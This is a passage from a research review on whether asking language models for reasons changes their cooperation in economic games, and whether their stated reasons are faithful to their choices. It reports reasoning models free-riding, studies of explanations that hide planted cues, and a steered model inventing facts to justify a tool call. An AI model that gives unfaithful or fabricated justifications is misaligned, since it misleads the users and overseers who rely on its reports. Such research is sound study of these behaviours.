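$$c_{B,R} - c_{A,D} = \underbrace{(c_{B,R} - c_{B,D})}_{\text{writing a trace}} + \underbrace{(c_{B,D} - c_{A,D})}_{\text{different weights}}.$$

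In the public goods game, o1 contributed 20% of the time and GPT-4o 96%, a gap of 76 percentage points. To tell how much of that gap comes from o1's reasoning trace, we would need to know how often o1 would contribute without one, but o1 always writes a trace. The trace could account for the whole gap, or o1 could be a less cooperative model that would have kept its points even without a trace.

The difference in weights may still be related to reasoning, because training a model to solve problems by writing reasoning traces may also change how it answers without them. Such a training effect could matter a great deal to anyone choosing a model, but it is separate from the effect of a user adding a line that asks for reasons.

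Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a cleaner comparison, because users can switch extended thinking on or off in the same model. Switching it on lowered cooperation by 4 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 6 in the public goods game, while o1 cooperated 79 and 76 points less than GPT-4o. But in the dictator game, Claude gave 9 points less with thinking on, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4o and o1.

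With the weights fixed, GPT-4o's contribution rate fell by 63 points when it had to reason in 15 steps, while Claude's fell by only 6 when it reasoned the way it had been trained to. The tests differed in both the model and how they produced the reasoning, and neither figure is a good estimate of the effect on a third model.

### Repeated games with rewards and punishments

A game with more rounds gives a reasoning model a selfish reason to cooperate, because partners can respond. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had groups of seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round every agent first chose between two institutions, one that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. An agent that contributed $c_i$ in an institution with $N$ members earned

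$$(20 - c_i) + \frac{1.6 \sum_j c_j}{N}$$

from this stage. If all seven joined the same institution, a contributed token returned about 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it. Each agent also had 20 further tokens, which members of the sanctioning institution could spend on each other. A reward cost 1 token and gave the recipient 1, and a punishment cost 1 and took 3 away. If everyone contributed everything, each agent finished the round with 52 tokens, and if nobody contributed, each finished with 40.

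Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted an agent as free-riding in any round where it contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The ordinary models are at the top of the table and the reasoning models below them:

| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Free-riding | Chose the sanctioning institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% |
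| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% |

In the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues that inspired the design, people contributed 18.3. They punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite.

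The researchers concluded that reasoning models often fail to sustain cooperation. However, every model in the table gave reasons, so the table supports the earlier finding less strongly than it seems to. The standard prompts required an explanation, with its field placed before the field for the choice, and the prompt about institutions also included the instruction to "reason deeply". Llama 3.3 wrote its reasons first and still contributed almost everything. The difference between Llama and o1-mini therefore can't simply be that one gave reasons and the other didn't. It could come from the additional trace that o1-mini writes or from the weights.

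Only the three o3-mini rows hold the model fixed, since low, medium and high effort are settings that control how much it reasons. Average contributions rose with effort, the opposite of what happened with GPT-4o. The evidence is thin because the high-effort row comes from a single run, due to cost. The average also doesn't show that nearly all high-effort contributions were either large or small, with 65.7% at 15 tokens or more and 29.5% at 5 or fewer.

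More reasoning effort didn't make the group richer, either. At high effort the agents averaged 36.95 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or sanctioned anyone. Contributions raise the average and rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, so punishment to enforce the norm must have removed more tokens than contributions added.

### What the agents gave as reasons

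Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the explanations into 15 types, and one explanation could belong to several. The types fell into four groups: economic reasons, social cooperation, managing risk, and controlling how the game develops. The researchers then compared the four ordinary models, whose cooperation grew over time, with o1-mini, whose cooperation collapsed. These are the shares of contribution decisions that came with each kind of reason:

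| Reason for the contribution | Ordinary models | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Any economic reason | 86.4% | 92.0% |
| Encouraging cooperation | 91.5% | 28.1% |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.6% | 35.9% |
| Free-riding on others | 0.1% | 28.3% |
| Moral considerations | 1.0% | 1.5% |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In this game, the equilibrium is for nobody to contribute.

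Both sides talked about money almost all the time, so an economic justification is of little use in predicting whether an agent will be generous. Llama 3.3 argued in one round that contributing all 20 tokens would increase the project's earnings and therefore its own. The two sides differed in whether the agent treated other players' behaviour as something its contribution could change. Moral reasons were nearly absent on both sides. They were more common, at 35.2%, when the ordinary models explained rewards and punishments.

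The agents also read their own explanations from the previous five rounds before choosing again, so earlier reasons could influence later choices. One medium-effort o3-mini agent contributed exactly 10 tokens in all 15 rounds. It first described 10 as a balance between private and group benefit, but by the last round it was defending 10 as the group's established norm. Pressure to stay consistent could explain this behavior, but so could imitation, since six copies of the same model were also contributing 10.

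An agent's experience in a game can also change the reasons it gives. An o1-mini agent joined the sanctioning institution in round 1, contributed 10 tokens and wrote about encouraging others to contribute. Other agents punished it, and it finished the round with a loss. In round 2 it moved to the institution without sanctions, contributed nothing and gave free-riding as its strategy. By round 6 it cited its profitable record of free-riding as a reason to continue. It began to argue for free-riding after it was punished, so the reasoning trace wasn't the only influence moving it away from cooperation.

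One study accidentally tested whether it matters if a model gives its choice before its reasons. To check that their results didn't depend on wording, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote the game as a story about a community project. The rewritten prompts for choosing an institution and a contribution put the choice field before the reasons field. Llama's average contribution hardly changed, from 18.71 to 18.79, while o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69.3% to 45.7%.

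For Llama, this suggests that writing reasons before the contribution wasn't what kept contributions high, although they were so close to the maximum of 20 that they had little room to rise. The result for o1-mini is harder to interpret because that model writes a reasoning trace before either field. The story itself could also have made o1-mini more cooperative. Each result comes from one run, and the agents could still read reasons from earlier rounds.

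### Newer models and the harmony game

De Melo, Feng and colleagues published a comparison with newer reasoning models in October 2026, in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*. They gave the models a 20-round prisoner's dilemma, presented as a choice between two investment projects. Each player earns 5 points if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 7 and the other earns 2.

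The partner was a script that was either generous, always rewarding cooperation and often forgiving defection, or extortionate, cooperating just enough to keep the model cooperating. The researchers also varied the reputation the model read about before the game and the facial expression it saw after each round, which made 18 conditions in total. They ran the older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) 39 times in each condition and the reasoning models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) 10 times in each.

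The earlier pattern didn't hold. Claude 3.5 cooperated in 56.8% of rounds and Claude 4.6 in 56.7%. GPT-4o was the least cooperative of the older models at 42.9%, while GPT-5.2 reached 54.4%. These averages don't show how strongly the reasoning models responded to their partners. They cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. Reputation also affected their cooperation, but facial expressions had no overall effect, although they had clearly influenced the older models.

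de Melo and colleagues added a control called the harmony game, which resembles the prisoner's dilemma but has no conflict of interest. The model's points are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 8 | 7 |
| Model defects | 7 | 3 |

Cooperating earns more whatever the partner does, so selfish and generous players should both cooperate every time. The older models cooperated in only about 60% of rounds. Claude 3.5 defected in one game based on the mistaken calculation that this would guarantee at least 7 points, but defecting earns 3 if the partner also defects. The reasoning models cooperated in every round, though the researchers ran them only once in each condition.

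This makes the older models' choices less reliable evidence of their generosity. In both games, a model that copies its partner without working out the payoffs will look cooperative with a cooperative partner and selfish with a selfish one. If a reasoning model later chooses differently, it may understand the game better but still care about the same things.

Perfect scores in the harmony game can't show what a reasoning model is aiming for, because cooperating serves every sensible aim. The last round of the prisoner's dilemma is more informative because the partner can no longer respond, and defecting earns at least 1 point more whatever the partner does. With generous partners, GPT-5.2 defected in the last round of all 90 games, and Claude 4.6 cooperated in all 90. Gemini 3 usually cooperated if the partner had a good reputation and usually defected if it had a bad one.

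All three models understood the harmony game and explained their choices, yet each treated the last round differently. Reasoning seems to have still allowed different prior norms to affect their choices. GPT-5.2 fits the earlier pattern of reasoning models becoming more selfish, since its predecessor GPT-4o nearly always cooperated in the last round with generous partners of good or unknown reputation. Claude 4.6 does not fit that pattern, because it cooperated in every last round with a generous partner, as Claude 3.5 had.

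The comparison doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from everything else that changed between model generations, as de Melo and colleagues acknowledge. In one check, they kept the weights fixed and turned the reasoning models' effort down to the minimum in the harmony game. The models still cooperated every time, except in one round when Claude 4.6 tried to pressure a partner that kept defecting. More reasoning at the time of the choice therefore probably doesn't explain much of the improvement over the older models, and some of that improvement likely comes from training.

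### Reasoning with an assigned attitude to fairness

None of these models had been trained to follow a norm that its reasoning could preserve or undermine. The nearest substitute is a norm given in the prompt. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, researchers told each player in an ultimatum game to be greedy, fair or selfless, and then varied how the players reasoned. The players divided $10 and, unlike in the standard game, a rejected offer led to another round, with at most five rounds in total.

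The agents reasoned in one of five ways. The first was to give a decision directly, and the second was to think step by step. The other three used theory of mind, which means working out what someone believes, wants and intends. Agents applied it to themselves, to the other player or to both. There were nine pairs of attitudes, five kinds of reasoning and six models, with ten games for each combination, for a total of 2,700 games.

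The researchers measured how far each agent strayed from its assigned attitude. They expected a greedy proposer to keep at least 70% at first, a fair one to keep 50% and a selfless one to keep no more than 30%. A greedy proposer that kept 60% would be 10 percentage points away. This measure is similar to the distance $d$ from the trained norm in the design described earlier, except that here the norm comes from an instruction, which the agent can reread before every offer.

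The researchers conclude in their abstract that theory-of-mind reasoning brought agents closer to the expected behaviour, but a footnote considerably weakens this conclusion. Their original analysis treated all the games as independent, although games played by the same model under the same conditions tend to be similar. When they used a statistical model that accounts for this, the effects of the reasoning methods mostly did not hold up, though those of the assigned attitudes largely did.

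The result is disappointing for a study with 540 games per method, but it doesn't prove that reasoning has no effect. The comparison also keeps the weights fixed, since each of the six models played under all five methods. Two of them, o3-mini and a version of DeepSeek-R1, write a reasoning trace even when the prompt asks for none, so they reasoned even when prompted to answer directly.

When asked to select a strategy from a list, with options such as "proposing greedily", the greedy and selfless agents nearly always selected one that matched their attitude, but the resulting splits were less extreme than the researchers expected. The researchers think preference training may hold models back from acting on extreme strategies. If that's right, an agent can correctly state the norm it was given and still drift towards its prior norm when it writes down a number.

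In October 2026 the researchers also corrected their analysis of these strategies. The original version included combinations of attitude and strategy that never occurred in the data. In the corrected results, agents came closer to the expected behaviour in nearly all cases when their strategy matched their attitude.

### Generous offers and the risk of rejection

Araujo and Uhlig studied the standard ultimatum game, which ends after one offer. They used stakes from $10 to $10,000 and told the model it was either playing for itself or advising a person. Its opponent was either a person or another AI. They ran each combination 50 times, always asking the model for its reasons, as described earlier.

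Although every model was asked for reasons, the average offers varied widely, from 7.5% of the money for GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for the small Llama 3.2. The experiment had no condition without this request, so it can't show whether asking for reasons changed any of the offers.

GPT-5 mini usually explained its low offers with the textbook argument that a rational responder accepts any amount above zero. The models that offered more than half usually treated rejection as the main danger and wrote that a larger offer made acceptance more likely. Mistral 7B advised one person to keep $1 and offer $9 to an AI, because this would make the person more likely to receive something.

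The larger Llama 3.3 offered more than 90% of the money on average when it played for itself against another AI, which is more than the risk of rejection can justify. When Araujo and Uhlig made it the responder, it accepted a minimum of about 10% on average. If it had assumed its opponent would respond as it did, it could have kept most of the money. On that assumption, the researchers estimated that it gave up 96% of the most it could have earned.

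Many models moved away from equal splits when the stakes or the opponent changed, but kept writing about fairness in their explanations. Some described the game as zero-sum, which it can't be if a rejection leaves both players with nothing. Others recommended tit-for-tat, which requires more than one round. Araujo and Uhlig warn against treating such explanations as evidence of how a model arrived at its offer.

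### Who asked for a justification

Most of these experiments don't give the model anyone to justify its choices to. Li and Shirado asked for reasoning steps or reflection, but never for an explanation to another person. In the ultimatum games with assigned attitudes, each agent kept its reasoning private. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say they asked for a verbal justification, but no other player could read it, and the prompts didn't mention any other reader.

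Araujo and Uhlig come closer, because a model that advises a person explains its offer to the client whose money is at stake. If models adjust their offers to whoever reads their reasons, they should offer less when advising a client. On average, four of the six models did. Compared with playing for themselves, DeepSeek offered 13 percentage points less, GPT-5 mini 10, the small Llama 5 and the large Llama 72. Gemma and Mistral showed no clear difference. But the client also gets the money, and a model might bargain harder for someone else even without having to explain itself. Separating the two effects would require a condition in which the model makes the client's offer without explaining it.

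de Melo and colleagues may already have better data. They asked the reasoning models to explain every decision, but left this request out of the main runs with the older models, because earlier research had found that asking a model to explain itself can change its behaviour. This adds another difference between the two generations. They also ran each older model five more times per condition with a request for an explanation after every round.

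Each model played 90 games with explanations and 702 without. The weights, partners and payoffs were the same in both sets. The paper uses the 90 games to illustrate how the models reasoned and doesn't compare cooperation rates between the two sets. The models explained each choice after making it, so any difference in the first round would have to come from the request to explain, if the models knew about it by then. Differences in later rounds would also include the effect of explanations the model had already written.

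## Whether the stated reason drives the choice

Cooperation can fall when a model writes out its reasoning before it chooses, but this doesn't show that the reasoning caused the fall. The model may already have been likely to make that choice and then written reasons that supported it. Researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations by changing the order of the reasons and the choice, and by interfering with the reasoning or the model's internal state. None of these experiments used a bargaining game.

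### Explaining before or after choosing

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, compared direct answers, choice-first and reasons-first on matched prompts. Three models took a survey in the role of a US resident with a given political party and housing situation. They said how far they supported an affordable-housing development and how they would vote on it, once for a site 1/8 mile from home and once for a site 2 miles away. Answers ran from 1 to 4, with higher numbers meaning more support. Each model answered 90 sets of prompts in each format, which gave 360 answers to compare with the direct ones:

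| Model | Same as direct answer, choice-first | Same as direct answer, reasons-first | Mean change, choice-first | Mean change, reasons-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% | +0.014 | −0.161 |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% | −0.044 | −0.011 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% | −0.003 | −0.356 |

Each answer is a single random sample, and the comparison has no second set of direct answers to show how often a model's answer changes by chance. The choice-first column gives a rough upper limit on that rate, because it also includes any effect of asking for reasons. The limit is low for Qwen and Gemma, at 3.6% and 1.4% of answers. Reasons-first changed 20.6% and 35.3% of their answers, so most of that change probably comes from the text they wrote before answering. The result for Phi-4 is less clear, because its answer already differed in 20.6% of choice-first cases, compared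 with 29.7% of reasons-first cases.

With reasons first, about 30% of Phi-4's answers changed, but its mean barely moved because 15.3% became less supportive and 14.4% became more supportive. Most of Gemma's changes were toward less support, and its mean fell by about a third of a point.

Cai and colleagues also counted how often topics came up in the explanations. When the reasons came first, references to distance rose by 32 percentage points for Qwen, 34 for Phi-4 and 14 for Gemma. These increases are weak evidence that writing about distance made the models warier of a nearby development, because Gemma's support fell the most while its references to distance rose the least, and Phi-4's references rose the most while its mean support barely changed. The researchers don't treat the counts as evidence of what caused the answers.

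Question order also affects the model's answers, as asking for reasons does. In the main part of the study, Qwen's support for a nearby site fell more when it played an owner than when it played a renter, and real owners and renters differed in the same way. Swapping the order of the near and far questions changed the size of Qwen's owner-renter difference by 0.367 points, which is more than the difference among the human respondents (0.285). A model whose answers depend this much on question order may also react to a request for reasons without weighing anything more carefully.

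### Reasons in moral dilemmas and gambles

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, also varied whether models decided or reasoned first, using 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model chooses which of two groups to save. They scored choices between groups of different sizes from 0 (always saving the lone individual) to 1 (always saving the larger group). Models averaged 0.641 when they decided first and 0.792 when they reasoned first.

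There was no direct-answer condition, so the difference of 0.151 is only between the two orders. Some of it could come from the wording of the instructions, since one told the model to think step by step before deciding and the other told it to decide and then explain.

The reasons changed too. Another model sorted them into consequentialist reasons, based on outcomes, and deontological reasons, based on duties and rules. Consequentialist reasons were more common by 5 percentage points when the models reasoned first and by 23 when they explained afterwards. So models that reasoned first saved more people but cited outcomes less.

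The way the categories are defined partly explains this apparent contradiction. The consequentialist category includes a person's future contribution to society, which could justify saving one doctor over five criminals. The deontological category includes the equal value of every life, which favours saving the five. Models that appealed to equality more often also tended to save the larger group more often. It is therefore hard to tell which choice a reason supports from a broad label such as "outcomes" or "fairness".

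Samway and colleagues found that the reasons models gave before deciding predicted their choices better than the reasons they gave afterwards. They suggest that reasoning before a decision gives a more faithful picture of how models make moral choices. However, these correlations compare one model with another, so they can't show that a given model would have chosen differently if it had written a different reason.

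The kind of explanation requested can also affect the choice. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) had 20 models choose between options such as an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a certain 3,500. The prompts asked for only the letter of the chosen option, the letter with a brief one-sentence explanation, or the letter with a brief mathematical explanation. The study compared the models' choices with those of a player who always takes the higher expected payoff. In this example that player gambles, because 80% of 5,000 is 4,000.

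A one-sentence explanation brought most ordinary chat models closer to this player, while a mathematical explanation often moved them away again. If extra computation caused the improvement, the mathematical explanation should have helped more than the single sentence. But the prompt mentioned the letter of the choice before the explanation, and Ge and colleagues didn't separate explanations written before the choice from those written after it. A model that wrote its letter first couldn't have used the mathematics, so any difference would have come from the request for an explanation. More than half of the reasoning models hardly changed.

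### Telling a model that it will have to justify itself

In all these experiments, the model gave reasons without being told it would have to defend them. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026), which repeated four studies of political opinion with ten models, came closer to testing accountability. In one of the original studies, people read about a 2007 US energy law and rated their support for it. Those who expected to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position, while those who expected to justify their opinion answered much like the control group.

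The models received the same instructions, but their standard prompt asked only for numbers. Any effect on a model without a reasoning trace would therefore come from expecting to justify itself, not from writing a justification. The paper doesn't report this effect separately. It compares the average answers of people and models across 15 conditions, which also differed in the parties that endorsed the law. Only two of the seven models with enough answers showed a statistically significant match with people, and both matches were moderate.

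The instructions seemed to affect whether some models answered at all. Claude 3 Haiku left many questions unanswered only when told it would have to justify a party affiliation. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku often failed to answer when the prompt contained nothing about justification. Researchers who drop missing answers could mistake these differences in response rate for changes of opinion.

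In a further test, Pate and colleagues had five models give their reasoning before their final answers. They distinguish this from accountability, because giving reasons doesn't require defending a position. In two of the four studies, they also asked the models to rate the arguments for and against a policy. They used Kendall's tau to check whether each model supported the policy more in conditions where it rated the supporting arguments higher. A value of 1 means that both measures rank the conditions in the same order.

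When GPT-4o mini gave its reasoning, tau rose from 0.53 to 0.79 in one study and from 0.39 to 0.65 in the other. The human values were 0.79 and 0.90. Tau also rose in most of the other comparisons, though it fell slightly for Qwen2.5-7B in one study. The models' opinions didn't become more like people's, but writing out reasons apparently made their answers fit together better. This is roughly what pressure for consistency would produce.

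### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasons reflect what produced the choice. An explanation can be persuasive without being faithful, and readers usually can't tell from the text whether it is faithful.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted cues in prompts and checked whether the models' explanations mentioned them. In one version, the correct option in every example question was (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on the next question, even when it was wrong, and wrote step-by-step arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Cues like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

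An explanation that omits the cue may still have affected the answer. The pattern could have led the model to write an argument for (A), which then led it to choose (A). Similarly, a bargaining agent might offer less to strangers with foreign names but write only about bargaining power. Its explanation would be unfaithful even if deleting the paragraph about bargaining power would raise the offer.

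Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a model's answer changed when they cut its written reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, paraphrased it or replaced it with filler. The answers depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and hardly at all in others. On most tasks, the larger and more capable models depended on it less, perhaps because they could find the answer without writing anything down. These were 2023 models, but researchers still use the same kinds of test.

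### Predicting the choice before the reasoning starts

As a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict something from them. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool, such as a weather service, or respond without one. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations at one point in the text, the probe computes

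$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}),$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of weights and $\sigma$ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ so that $\hat{y}$ is close to 1 when the model goes on to call a tool and close to 0 when it doesn't.

The researchers took the activations just before the model wrote the first token of its trace. They scored the probe by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen tool call above a randomly chosen case without one, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe scored above 0.90 in every test, across two models and two sets of tasks. Its prediction at the start of the trace matched its prediction at the end in more than 80% of cases, and the later prediction almost always matched what the model did.

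Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found something similar for refusals. Their probes used the activations at the first token of the trace to predict whether four reasoning models would refuse a request, and scored between 0.84 and 0.95. A probe that used only the first word did little better than chance, so the activations held predictive information that the word did not.

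These results show that a model's choice is often predictable from the prompt. That isn't surprising when the prompt nearly determines the right choice. If a user asks for the weather and the only available tool reports the weather, a good model should call that tool, whether or not its reasoning affects the choice. Ri and colleagues make the same point about requests that are plainly harmful or harmless.

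Probes have a more basic limit in bargaining experiments, which often run one prompt many times. Before the model writes anything, its activations are the same in every run. If it offers 30 in 60% of runs and 50 in the rest, a probe of those activations can at best detect that the model leans towards 30, but can't predict which offer a particular run will end with. To explain the differences between runs, researchers have to look at the text the model writes afterwards.

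### Pushing the model towards the other choice

A prediction doesn't show that the activations cause the choice, so Esakkiraja and colleagues also changed them. They averaged the activations before tool calls and the activations before responses without a tool, and took the difference between the two averages, $\mathbf{v}$. They then ran the model on new examples while adding a multiple of that difference:

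$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha \mathbf{v}.$$

In this technique, called steering, a positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards calling a tool and a negative one pushes it away. At the strongest settings, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the task and the direction. A comparable push derived from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool changed the volume. Without steering, the model said it couldn't play music. With steering, it wrote in its trace that the request was about playing music, not the volume, but then treated the volume tool as a way to play the song and set the volume to 100.

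Two other models sorted the steered traces into categories. In one of the two sets of tasks, they agreed on 58 cases where steering had made Qwen3 call a tool it would not otherwise have called. In 53 of them, Qwen3 supported the call with facts, default values or user wishes that it had invented. In the other five, it acknowledged a problem, such as missing information, and then dismissed it on weak grounds.

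This looks like motivated reasoning. The researchers started the push, and the text supplied arguments for where it led. But the push continued while the model wrote its trace, so it may have worked by changing the arguments, which then changed the decision. Qwen3 can also run without a trace, and steering at the same strength then had less effect:

| What the steering did to Qwen3-4B | Decisions reversed with a trace | Decisions reversed without a trace |
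|---|---|---|
| Prevented a tool call, first set of tasks | 49% | 18% |
| Caused a tool call, first set of tasks | 62% | 29% |
| Prevented a tool call, second set of tasks | 26% | 20% |
| Caused a tool call, second set of tasks | 53% | 27% |

The large effect of removing the trace suggests that the trace does more than report a settled decision. Each biased sentence may have made the next one more likely, eventually leading the model to a biased decision. However, the researchers also steered the model at every token, so the steering had more chances to affect a longer output.

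A follow-up experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving the steered trace to the same model with steering switched off. If the model still calls the tool, the text is enough to produce the decision. If it goes back to declining, steering acted on the decision more directly.

### Stopping the reasoning partway

Ri and colleagues tested the reasoning text by cutting it short. For each prompt they sampled eight traces, kept the first 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of each one, and sampled eight final responses from every partial trace. If $q$ is the share of those eight responses that refuse, then

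$$4q(1-q)$$

measures how much they disagree. It is 0 when all eight refuse or all eight comply, and 1 when they split evenly. If each response were a coin toss, the average would be 0.875.

The actual average was below 0.2 for every model when the researchers kept only 20% of the trace, and it fell further as they kept more. An average of 0.2 would result if slightly under half of the partial traces had one dissenting response out of eight and the rest had none. Ri and colleagues conclude that the later part of a trace mostly continues in a direction already set.

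But this measure only compares responses that follow the same partial trace. Suppose half the traces for a prompt begin by calling the request dangerous and always lead to refusal, while the other half begin by calling it harmless and always lead to compliance. The score would be 0, even though the opening sentences had decided everything. The variance of the outcome for one prompt splits into two parts:

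$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{refusal}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}_{\text{within a partial trace}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(q)}_{\text{between partial traces}}.$$

$q$ is the true probability of refusal after a given partial trace, which the eight responses estimate. The test measures the first part. The second part would show how much refusal depends on which opening the model happened to write. It may be small for these models, since the probes predicted most outcomes from the first token, but a bargaining experiment should report both. Pressure for consistency would also produce an opening that fixes the offer.

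The researchers also looked for places where a trace switched between arguing for refusal and for compliance. About 74% of these switches came when at least 95% of the model's possible responses already agreed, so a trace can look like a debate when the outcome is nearly settled.

In a separate comparison, Ri and colleagues sampled 32 responses with the trace and 32 without it for every prompt, and recorded whether the majority of each set refused. Depending on the model and the kind of prompt, the majority stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. This measure can miss large changes, because a prompt whose refusal rate falls from 90% to 55% still counts as unchanged.

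Where the majority did change, three models became more willing to comply with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse both. Reasoning also affected models differently in the cooperation games. No model became better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones, even when the researchers counted smaller shifts.

### Replacing the reasons

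The most direct way to test whether the content of a reason matters is to replace it. In a transplant test, the experimenter takes reasoning the model wrote before one decision, inserts it before another, and lets the model choose. If the choice changes to match the inserted reasoning, the model is using that reasoning. If the choice stays the same, something else determines it, such as the prompt or a strong habit from training.

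In a bargaining game, the experimenter could swap the explanations the model wrote before offering 30 with those it wrote before offering 50. The explanations would have to end before naming an amount. Otherwise, a model that reads "so I will offer 50" might copy the number, which would show only that it can follow its own instructions.

Inserted text can also disrupt a model because it doesn't fit the conversation. A useful control is to insert reasoning from another run of the same game that ended in the same offer. If the offer still changes, some of the effect comes from inserting text at all. The control also shows how much offers vary when the argument stays roughly the same but its wording changes.

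Replacing the reasons with meaningless filler of the same length tests whether the extra text alone changes the choice. Lanham and colleagues used strings of dots, which didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of real reasoning on their tasks didn't come from length alone. If dots raised a bargaining agent's offer from 30 to 50, the change wouldn't require the content of its reasons. If they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because a model may not be able to use dots for computation the way it uses words. Relevant text that takes no side, such as a restatement of the rules, would be a better second control.

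### How an early lean and a later reason can both matter

A choice can be predictable before the model writes anything and still depend entirely on what it writes. Probe results that seem to show the prompt decides are therefore compatible with transplant results that seem to show the reasoning decides.

An agent that divides money with other players might write about bargaining power 95% of the time with companies and about equal treatment 95% of the time with charities. Suppose it always offers 30 after writing about bargaining power and 50 after writing about equal treatment. A probe that detects only whether the other player is a company or a charity would predict 95% of offers correctly before the agent wrote any reasons. Yet swapping the two kinds of reasons would change every offer.

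In the notation used earlier, $p(r \mid x, j)$ is concentrated on one kind of reason for each prompt, while $p(a \mid x, j, r)$ depends only on the reason. A second agent could offer 95% of companies 30 and 95% of charities 50 without using a reason, then write one to match the offer. The probe would score both agents the same, so only a test that changes the reasons can tell them apart.

Real models probably fall somewhere between the two. Giving reasons first changed between a fifth and about a third of the survey answers, and switching on the trace changed the majority response for up to 30% of the safety prompts. The tests differ too much to average these figures. In both tests, most choices stayed the same, but enough changed to matter to someone who relies on the agent.

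Calling tools and refusing requests are also poor substitutes for dividing money. The prompt often contains enough information to show whether a tool fits, and developers train models extensively on what to refuse. The rules of a dictator game don't determine how much to give, so the stated reason might influence that choice more. But an agent trained on thousands of splits at 30 may favour that offer as strongly as other models favour refusing a dangerous request.

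The lean could also be weaker in games that the agent hasn't trained on. If so, a probe should predict the agent's offers less well in those games, and transplanted reasons should change the offers more. Asking for reasons would then leave the trained norm mostly intact in games where the developer had tested it, but weaken it in other games. An experimenter could check this by running the same probe and transplants on familiar and unfamiliar games.

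## Agents trained in games on rewards for actions or for reasons

Testing whether giving reasons weakens a trained norm requires an agent that has been trained to follow one. Most of the models described so far were used as their developers released them. A few researchers have instead trained models on games, and one of them compared rewarding moral actions with rewarding moral reasons.

### Rewarding moral actions

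Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used reinforcement learning to train a small language model in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 4 and the other player nothing. The model played against either tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move, or a second language model that was learning at the same time.

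Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Tennant and colleagues instead calculated a moral reward from what happened in the game. They tried several formulas based on two ethical traditions. A utilitarian reward depends on the outcome for everyone, while a deontological reward depends on whether the action follows a rule.

Utilitarian and deontological rewards both favour cooperation, but they can teach different norms. Suppose the utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points. If the partner cooperates, the total is 6 when the agent cooperates and 4 when it defects. If the partner defects, the totals are 4 and 2, so the agent should always cooperate. Suppose the deontological reward only penalises defecting against a partner who has just cooperated. An agent trained on it is free to defect against a defector. The two agents would behave identically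 with a partner who always cooperated, so an experimenter would need a partner who sometimes defects to tell them apart.

The moral rewards could make an agent unlearn a selfish strategy it had developed in earlier training. Some of the moral strategies also carried over to other matrix games, where each player picks from a few options and a table gives the points. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) are not convinced that this shows generalisation, because the training was long and the test games resembled the training game.

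They also object that the reward didn't depend on the model's reasoning. An agent that cooperates can earn the full reward whether it does so because it cares about its partner's points or because it expects retaliation if it defects.

### Fine-tuning on selfish and moral solutions

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used supervised fine-tuning to make two agents from GPT-4o. The "rational" agent considers only its own payoff. The "moral" agent balances its payoff against the Kantian question of what would happen if everyone acted as it does. The researchers worked out the best strategies for each preference and trained the agents on those strategies and the reasoning behind them.

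Economists often write the moral preference as

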